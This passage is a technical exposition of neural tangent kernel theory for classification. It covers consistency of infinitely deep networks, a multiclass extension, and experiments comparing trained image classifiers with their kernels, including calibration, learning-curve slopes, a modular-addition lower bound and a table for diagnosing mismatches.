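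If both means are zero, each layer roughly squares small similarities. After many layers, the similarity to the nearest training example is far larger than any other, so the network predicts that example's label. With noisy labels, the resulting error is higher than the Bayes error, because the neighbour's label is drawn from nearly the same probabilities as the true label and the two agree with probability Σ_c p_c², where p_c is the probability of class c. With class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 the error is 32%, and with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 it is 66%.

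### The singular kernel and the condition for consistency

In the remaining row, φ has mean zero and φ′ has a nonzero mean. Let A be the square of the mean of φ′, and let B be the mean of (φ′)².

1. While the inputs are still very similar, each layer multiplies the gap 1 − z by about B, which is greater than 1. A gap that starts out small needs about log(1/(1 − z))/log B layers to become large.
2. After that, each layer multiplies the similarity by about A, which is less than 1.

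A close pair starts shrinking later than a distant pair and so ends up more similar by a factor of 1/A for every layer of delay. This gives a similarity proportional to (1 − z)^(−a/2) for close pairs, or 1/distance^a, with

a = 2 log(1/A)/log B

The preprint *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) proves that the NTK has the same singularity once one divides out a factor common to all pairs. Because the similarity between different training inputs vanishes relative to the diagonal, the kernel matrix becomes proportional to the identity. Inverting it then does not change the predicted label, and the classifier is a weighted vote.

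The vote is consistent when a = d, or equivalently log(1/A)/log B = d/2. This result relies on a 1998 theorem by Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak about voting with weights 1/distance^d.

The number of examples between distance ρ and 2ρ from a test input grows as ρ^d, and each has a weight of about ρ^(−a), so the exponent a must equal d for every doubling of the distance to contribute the same total weight. As n grows, the nearest neighbour moves closer and the number of doublings within any small distance increases. Nearby examples then hold almost all the weight, but no single one dominates, so their label noise averages out. If a is larger than d, a few nearest examples dominate and the noise remains. If a is smaller, distant examples dominate and the result is close to a majority vote.

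The number of doublings grows only as (log₂ n)/d, so with a million examples and d = 10 there are about two. Radhakrishnan and colleagues accordingly cite a logarithmic rate of convergence for singular kernels and conclude that such networks would need very many examples.

For d = 2, a suitable activation function is

φ(x) = [x³ + (√6 − 3)x]/√12

Here g(z) = (z + z³)/2, so A = g′(0) = 1/2 and B = g′(1) = 2. Each layer roughly halves small similarities and doubles small gaps between a similarity and 1, and a = 2 as required. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give a cubic polynomial for every d ≥ 2. For tanh, sine and the error function, log(1/A)/log B is close to 1/2, which is the required value only for data on a circle.

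### The same limit with C classes

These theorems concern the sign of one score, and the published version does not extend them to more classes. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024), which uses the result, also restates the consistency test with labels of 1 and −1. The multiclass version below is derived from the proof of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who do not state it.

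With one-hot labels, the limiting score for class c is proportional to the total weight of that class's examples. Dividing every score by the total weight of all examples does not change the argmax, and it gives a weighted fraction for each class that estimates p_c(x).

The convergence result in the preprint holds for any bounded numerical target, including 0 or 1, so each of the C fractions converges to its p_c(x). The argmax therefore converges to the most probable class wherever that class is unique. Where several classes tie for most probable, choosing any of them gives the same error. The condition a = d doesn't involve C, and the most probable class doesn't need a probability above one half. The other two limits also extend to C classes, with one predicting the label of the nearest example and the other predicting the most common class. If all C classes are equally common, the majority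 vote is tied and does no better than guessing.

### Scores near zero

The class scores tend to zero at every input outside the training set, so the infinitely deep network is useless for regression. Its predicted labels are still informative because all the scores shrink by a common factor.

Suppose that a test input has an inner product of 0.9 with one example of class 1, 0.6 with three examples of class 2 and 0.6 with one example of class 3. With the cubic activation above and 20 hidden layers, the scores are about

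| Class | Score | Score divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.11 |

The classifier clearly picks class 1, but whichever class is correct, its squared error agrees to about ten digits with that of a classifier that outputs zero.

A single network generally won't reproduce this ranking. Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave out the initial function f₀, and they note that this corresponds to averaging infinitely many networks. By the covariance formula for trained networks, the part of f₀ that remains after training has a standard deviation of about 1 at this test input, more than ten billion times the lead of class 1. A single network would therefore label the input almost at random, and detecting the lead would require averaging more than 10²⁰ networks. Starting the output at exactly zero avoids this problem in the infinite-width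 limit.

### Networks of ordinary depth

The consistency theorem takes the width to infinity first, then the depth, then the number of examples. It does not show that a network with a fixed number of layers is consistent when it fits noisy labels exactly, and Beaglehole and colleagues prove that such networks are inconsistent for some distributions.

The majority-vote result does not mean that practical ReLU networks ignore their inputs. With three hidden layers, the ReLU kernel still gives clearly different values to close and distant pairs, and the theorem of Hu and colleagues shows that a shallow network with a ridge or early stopping can approach the Bayes error. Biases also affect the deep limit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that a tanh network becomes a singular-kernel classifier without biases, but a majority vote if its biases have a suitable variance.

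*Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, outside the kernel regime, wide and deep ReLU classifiers can reach the Bayes error for every distribution. Its networks include minimisers of a loss, which gradient descent need not find in the kernel regime, so the theorem does not contradict the majority-vote result.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested their cubic and sine activations at finite depth, on 90 classification tasks with fewer than 5,000 training examples and three larger tasks with fewer than 15 features. Choosing among these activations by grid search gave better results than ReLU networks, ReLU kernels and 179 standard classifiers. These results support trying other activation functions in shallow kernels, but they are not evidence of consistency, which concerns unlimited data.

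## Comparing the prediction with trained networks

The consistency results concern unlimited data, so only experiments can show whether the prediction is right for a particular network at a particular n. So far, its accuracy depends on the architecture. On ten-class image data, averages of wide fully connected networks have almost exactly the same error rate as their kernel. Convolutional networks usually do better than their kernels, and on two-class image tasks their error also falls faster as n grows. On one arithmetic task with many classes, kernels provably need far more examples than networks that learn features.

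### What a fair test requires

The kernel prediction has to use the same layers, nonlinearity, initial variances, label code and preprocessing as the trained network. Lee's 2020 comparison of finite and infinite networks included whitening, which makes the variances along the images' principal directions more equal. On CIFAR-10, whitening cut the error of one convolutional NTK from 23.0% to 16.8% and that of the corresponding trained network from 19.4% to 16.3%. Comparing the whitened kernel with the unwhitened network would make the kernel look better, although the network has the lower error when both receive the same images.

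The learning rate must stay below the threshold at which the linearised model diverges, and the ridge must be calculated from the penalty or the stopping time. Lee's loss averages over the C classes as well as the n examples, which slows training by a factor of C. The ridge that mimics stopping after time t at learning rate η is therefore about nC/(ηt). With ten outputs, the single-output formula n/(ηt) gives a ridge ten times too small.

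The linearisation error grows with the number of training examples n, so a network of fixed width can match the kernel prediction at 1,000 examples and deviate from it at 50,000, which changes the slope of its learning curve. Raising the width at the largest n until the curve stops changing fixes this.

Accuracy alone is weak evidence of agreement. On MNIST, the best NNGP classifier and the best trained network in the first tests by Lee and colleagues differed by only 11 of the 10,000 test images, and a fresh test set could easily reverse their order. Comparing the predicted labels image by image is a stricter test, especially with many classes. If two classifiers are each right on 60% of images and make independent mistakes, they agree on 52% of images when there are two classes, because two wrong labels are always the same. With ten classes and evenly spread mistakes, they agree on only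 38%. A useful baseline is how often two trained networks agree when they differ only in their initialisation.

In kernel theory, the formula for the highest of C scores also gives the probability, over random initialisations, that a network chooses a given label for an image. One can group the test images by this probability and compare it with the fraction of trained networks that chose the label. This tests the argmax step separately from the squared error.

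### Ten-class experiments on images

In the first experiments with deep NNGP kernels, Lee and colleagues found that the accuracy of trained networks approached that of the kernel as width grew. They also found that the Gaussian process's variance at a test image correlated strongly with its prediction error on that image.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first practical algorithm for computing the NTK of convolutional networks exactly. Their best kernel had 11 layers and global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image before the last layer. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was about 23%, ten percentage points lower than that of the best earlier Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. They concluded that infinitely wide networks do not perform much worse than finite ones.

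*Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared convolutional NTKs with ResNet-34, training each on 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images. With 320 images, or about 32 per class, the best kernel mislabelled 63.4% of test images and the network 66.9%. At 640 images the kernel's advantage was one percentage point, about the size of the variation between runs, and at 1,280 the network could do better. The kernel was not the kernel of ResNet-34, so the comparison did not test a prediction of the network's error. It does show that which classifier does better can depend on the number of training images.

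Lee's is the most informative ten-class test because it compared each architecture with its own kernel. The fully connected networks had three layers of width 2,048, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. All used ReLU units and were trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, centred one-hot labels and a small constant learning rate. The table gives the misclassification rates.

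| Predictor | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 54% | 39% | 19% |
| One trained network, initial scores subtracted | 48% | 42% | 18% |
| Average of 64 trained networks | 42% | 29% | 15% |
| Average of linearised networks | 42% | 35% | Did not converge |
| Infinite-width NTK | 42% | 33% | 23% |
| Infinite-width NNGP | 41% | 33% | 22% |

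In the fully connected column, the last four predictors agree to within about one point. A single network does much worse, as the theory predicts, because its initial function adds variance. Subtracting the initial scores closes only half of the gap. A linearised network with its initial scores subtracted is regression with the empirical NTK, and it still mislabelled 48% of the images. Most of the remaining six points therefore come from the randomness of the kernel at width 2,048, which averaging over networks also removes.

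The agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks because the 42% for the NTK is not purely a prediction. Lee chose the ridge penalty for the infinite-width kernels by validation accuracy, while the networks were trained without a penalty.

Without pooling, the linearised convolutional networks come close to the infinite-width kernel, but the average of the trained networks is several points better than either. The trained networks differ from the linearised ones only in that their gradients change during training, so this change must account for the gain. Lee attributes part of the gain to weight sharing. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, but in the infinite-width limit this has no effect on the outputs unless the network also pools. Among convolutional networks without pooling, a wide one lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network when Lee shifted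 or cropped the test images, while a narrower one with weight decay lost it much more slowly.

With pooling, even a single trained network has lower error than both kernels. The linearised network cannot be used to find out why, because after more than ten million steps it had fitted less than 90% of the training labels. It fits them this slowly because pooling makes the kernel matrix much worse conditioned.

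Ordinary training methods widen the difference for convolutional networks. Weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping together reduced the error of a single network without pooling from 39% to 23%, ten points below the error of its NTK. The same methods reduced the fully connected network's error only to 45%, which is above that of its NTK.

### Larger datasets and more classes

Networks usually train with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Kernel regression could use little augmentation until 2023, when Adlam and colleagues solved regressions with millions of examples. They expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with flips, crops and colour changes.

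| Architecture | Kernel, augmented data | Network, augmented data, small learning rate | Network, augmented data, large learning rate and weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 35.9% | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 18.7% | 16.1% | 14.4% |

For a ten-layer convolutional architecture with pooling, the augmented kernel reached 8.8% error, a record for kernel methods at the time, and the corresponding finite network reached 4.0%. Augmentation therefore explains part of the difference between kernels and networks, but the network still makes fewer than half as many errors as the kernel.

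Adlam and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-5m, the squared error fell as a power of n over four to five orders of magnitude, beginning at about 100 examples. The slope was steeper for convolutional kernels than for fully connected ones, and steeper still with pooling. It was steepest on held-out CIFAR-5m images, less steep on CIFAR-10 and least steep on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set. A measured slope can therefore differ from the predicted one because the test images come from a different source than the training images.

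Tiny ImageNet had the most classes of any dataset in these experiments, with 200 classes and 500 training images per class. The best kernel mislabelled 55.3% of the test images. Without augmentation, the published error rates for two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ConvMixer-16, were 56.9% and 54.6%. Neither network has the kernel's architecture, so the similar error rates are only weak evidence of how well the theory predicts the error of a 200-class network.

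### Confidence as well as labels

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Accuracy doesn't measure this, since multiplying every score by ten leaves the predicted labels unchanged but makes the softmax probabilities far more extreme. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between mean confidence and accuracy over groups of test images with similar confidence.

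Adlam and colleagues (2020) compared softmax networks with Bayesian classifiers that put a softmax on the NNGP. They trained both on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean images, on images with heavy artificial fog, and on house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

| Test images | Measure | Fully connected network | Its NNGP | Convolutional network | Its NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
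| CIFAR-10 | Wrong labels | 51.3% | 48.2% | 42.4% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.209 | 0.072 | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| Heavy fog | Wrong labels | 75.9% | 74.9% | 71.3% | 71.1% |
| Heavy fog | Calibration error | 0.279 | 0.057 | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| SVHN | Mean confidence | 54% | 34% | 72% | 46% |

On images with heavy fog, the convolutional network and its NNGP had almost the same error rate, but the network's calibration error was three times the NNGP's. Adlam and colleagues tuned the kernel first and gave the network the same settings. Tuning the network separately improved its accuracy but left its calibration broadly the same.

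These results are not evidence against the kernel theory of training, because the NNGP posterior is not a prediction for a network with all its layers trained. Adlam and colleagues infer that the overconfidence comes partly from training, rather than from the distribution of random initial functions. This fits the earlier finding that training with cross-entropy and no penalty keeps increasing the differences between the scores.

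### Networks whose error falls faster

Any comparison at a single n depends on the choice of n. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares slopes instead, fitting the misclassification rate as a constant times n^(−β) for three predictors: a convolutional network with pooling, its empirical NTK at initialisation and its infinite-width NTK. The paper trains all three on squared error with the same optimiser and settings, in a convention that guarantees the same result at infinite width. The task is to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m.

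| Predictor | β | Factor in n that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 64 channels | 0.307 | 10 |
| Network, 16 channels | 0.276 | 12 |
| Network, 1,024 channels | 0.279 | 12 |
| Network, learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 8 |
| Network, learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 14 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 |

Lowering the learning rate moves the slope towards the kernel's, but a tenfold reduction closes less than half the gap. The network also outperforms the kernel when trained with the full dataset at each step, without momentum, or without early stopping.

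The network must match its NTK at infinite width, so if it does better than the NTK at ordinary widths, its error must eventually rise with width. Vyas and colleagues looked for this rise with n fixed at 4,000. The network's error first fell with width and then began to rise towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The rise was clearer in a second task, telling odd from even house numbers with 1,000 examples, where they could train networks with up to 4,096 channels. The empirical NTK improved steadily with width.

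In one experiment, networks were trained on 1,000 to about a million images, and each network's final empirical NTK was used to fit a separate regression on 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images classified better. Freezing the kernel after training on a fixed number of images did not reproduce the network's slope. In another experiment, the kernel kept improving through most of the training run, so measuring drift over only the first few epochs can miss much of the change.

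Both tasks have two classes, which kept the kernel computations feasible. The results therefore show the difference in slope for one score, but not how that difference depends on C. Lee's pooling networks beat their kernels on ten classes, which suggests that the advantage is not limited to two-class tasks.

### Addition with many classes

For one task there is a proof. The input is a pair of whole numbers a and b from 0 to C − 1, each given as a one-hot vector, and the label is the remainder when a + b is divided by C. There are C classes and C² possible pairs. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove a lower bound for every kernel method that treats the names of the numbers and labels as arbitrary, as a fully connected network with ordinary random initialisation does. Its average squared error, as a share of the error of outputting zero for every class, is at least

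1 − 1/C − (n/C²) exp(2/(C − 1))

With C = 97, this is 48% when half of the 9,409 pairs are training examples and 89% when a tenth are. A kernel method therefore needs to train on a constant fraction of all pairs to achieve low squared error.

The proof counts dimensions.

1. Write the scores for all inputs and classes as one list of C³ numbers. The correct list has a 1 in C² places and 0 elsewhere.
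2. Because names are arbitrary, the method learns the true addition table exactly as well, on average, as any table that results from renaming the first numbers, the second numbers and the labels.
3. After training on n pairs, a kernel method can output only combinations of nC fixed lists, one for each training pair and class. The kernel does not depend on the labels, so these lists are the same whichever renamed table supplies them.
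4. Each renamed table is the constant 1/C plus a remainder that sums to zero whenever one varies a, b or the class alone. Such remainders fill a space of (C − 1)³ dimensions, and the renamed tables spread evenly over all of it.
5. A set of nC lists can therefore capture on average at most a share nC/(C − 1)³ of the remainder, which is about n/C² for large C.

There are (C − 1)³ directions, so with two classes there is only one. The only renamed tables are then "the numbers differ" and "the numbers are equal", and a single function describes both. With ten classes there are 729 directions, and with 97 there are 884,736, a difficulty that doesn't arise in the two-class problem.

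A shorter argument applies to the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network. The kernel between two pairs depends only on how many numbers they share, and an unseen pair shares at most one with any training pair. Each class score at an unseen pair is therefore a function of a plus a function of b. Over the full set of pairs, the addition table is uncorrelated with every such function except the constant.

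The bound does not directly cover wrongly predicted labels, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave that case open. Scores of this restricted form can sometimes rank classes perfectly. For example, in ordinary addition without remainders, each class c can have the score 2c(a + b) − c², which is a function of a plus a function of b and is highest at c = a + b.

Networks that learn features can adapt their functions to the labels. Mohamadi and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. If it fits the training labels with close to the largest possible margin relative to its largest weight, its misclassification rate is at most of order √(C^(5/3)/n), up to logarithms. Somewhat more than C^(5/3) examples are then enough for a low error rate, or about 100,000 of the million pairs when C = 1,000. The saving is modest for small C. Their classification experiments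 used 2C^(5/3) pairs, which would be 44% of the table for C = 97.

These experiments also show when the kernel description fails. Under cross-entropy, the network fitted its training pairs while the empirical NTK barely changed, and it labelled new pairs badly. Long afterwards, the kernel changed sharply and test accuracy rose, a delay known as grokking. A small transformer behaved similarly. Smaller initial weights shortened the delay, and sometimes eliminated it, because the network left the kernel regime before fitting the training set. Mohamadi and colleagues measured the kernel using only the first class's score, so they did not track the entries that link different classes.

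### A limit and the networks in use

One can read this evidence as support for kernel theory. The theory describes a limit, and the experiments approach that limit where they can. Lee's fully connected networks match their kernel after averaging over initialisations, and the convolutional networks of Vyas and colleagues move towards theirs as width grows. The stopping-time result that Li and colleagues review guarantees that very wide networks with one hidden layer also stay close to their kernel. Even in the addition task, the kernel description holds while the network fits its training set.

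On the other reading, the networks used in practice are far from this limit. Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence requires a width much larger than n, while nearly all overparameterised networks on natural tasks have a width much smaller than n. In their experiments, intermediate widths work best, and the theory does not apply there. Li and colleagues also note the common view that neural networks' advantage comes from feature learning.

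The two readings differ more over which networks matter than over the facts. For a fully connected classifier trained gently on squared error, the kernel prediction is good enough to use if one adds the variance of a single network. For a convolutional classifier in ordinary use, the predicted error rate can be off by a factor of two, and the predicted number of extra examples needed to halve the error can be off by more. Single networks can do better or worse than the kernel, so its error can't be relied on as an upper or lower bound.

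Some of the theory may hold outside the kernel regime. Karkada and colleagues trained feature-learning fully connected networks on CIFAR-5m and found that they learned Hermite polynomials in the order that the kernel's eigenvalues predict. However, the kernel does not predict the error of such networks.

The newer image tests with real labels, by Karkada and colleagues and by Plenk and colleagues, add little evidence about problems with many classes because both used binary labels. Lee's ten-class comparison from 2020 remains the most complete of those described here, but it used only one training set size, so it did not test the predicted slope.

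### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a trained network disagrees with the prediction, training the linearised network as well helps find the cause. If the linearised network matches the kernel prediction but the original network does not, the gradients changed during training. If the linearised network also differs from the kernel prediction, the usual causes are finite width, unfinished training or an error in the kernel calculation. The table lists other symptoms.

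| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The empirical NTK drifts during training | Too little width, a high learning rate, weight decay, or cross-entropy without a penalty | Repeat at two larger widths and a lower learning rate. Fit a regression with the kernel from before and after training: if the later one classifies better, the network has learned features |
| The squared error is right but the accuracy is wrong | The argmax step omits the covariances between class scores or the spread from the initial function | Put the measured means and covariances of the scores into the argmax calculation and see whether the accuracy then matches |
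| One class is never predicted | Unequal shrinkage of the class scores, often because the class is rare | Compute the kernel classifier's error for each class. If it also misses the class, the theory is describing the network correctly. If only the network misses it, check the label code and class weights |
| The network's error falls faster with n than predicted | Feature learning, or a width that is too small at large n | Increase the width at the largest n and see whether the slope moves towards the prediction |
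| One network is much worse than predicted, but the average of many is right | Variance from the initial function and from the random finite-width kernel | Subtract the initial scores, then increase the width |
| The accuracy matches but the predicted labels differ | The two classifiers have similar error rates by coincidence | Compare the disagreement with that between two networks that differ only in initialisation |
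| The test error drops long after the network has fitted its training set | The network left the kernel regime late | Measure the empirical NTK over the whole run, including the entries between classes |
| The kernel's predictions become erratic above some n | Rounding errors, which Lee found from about 10,000 images with pooling in single precision | Recompute the kernel in double precision |
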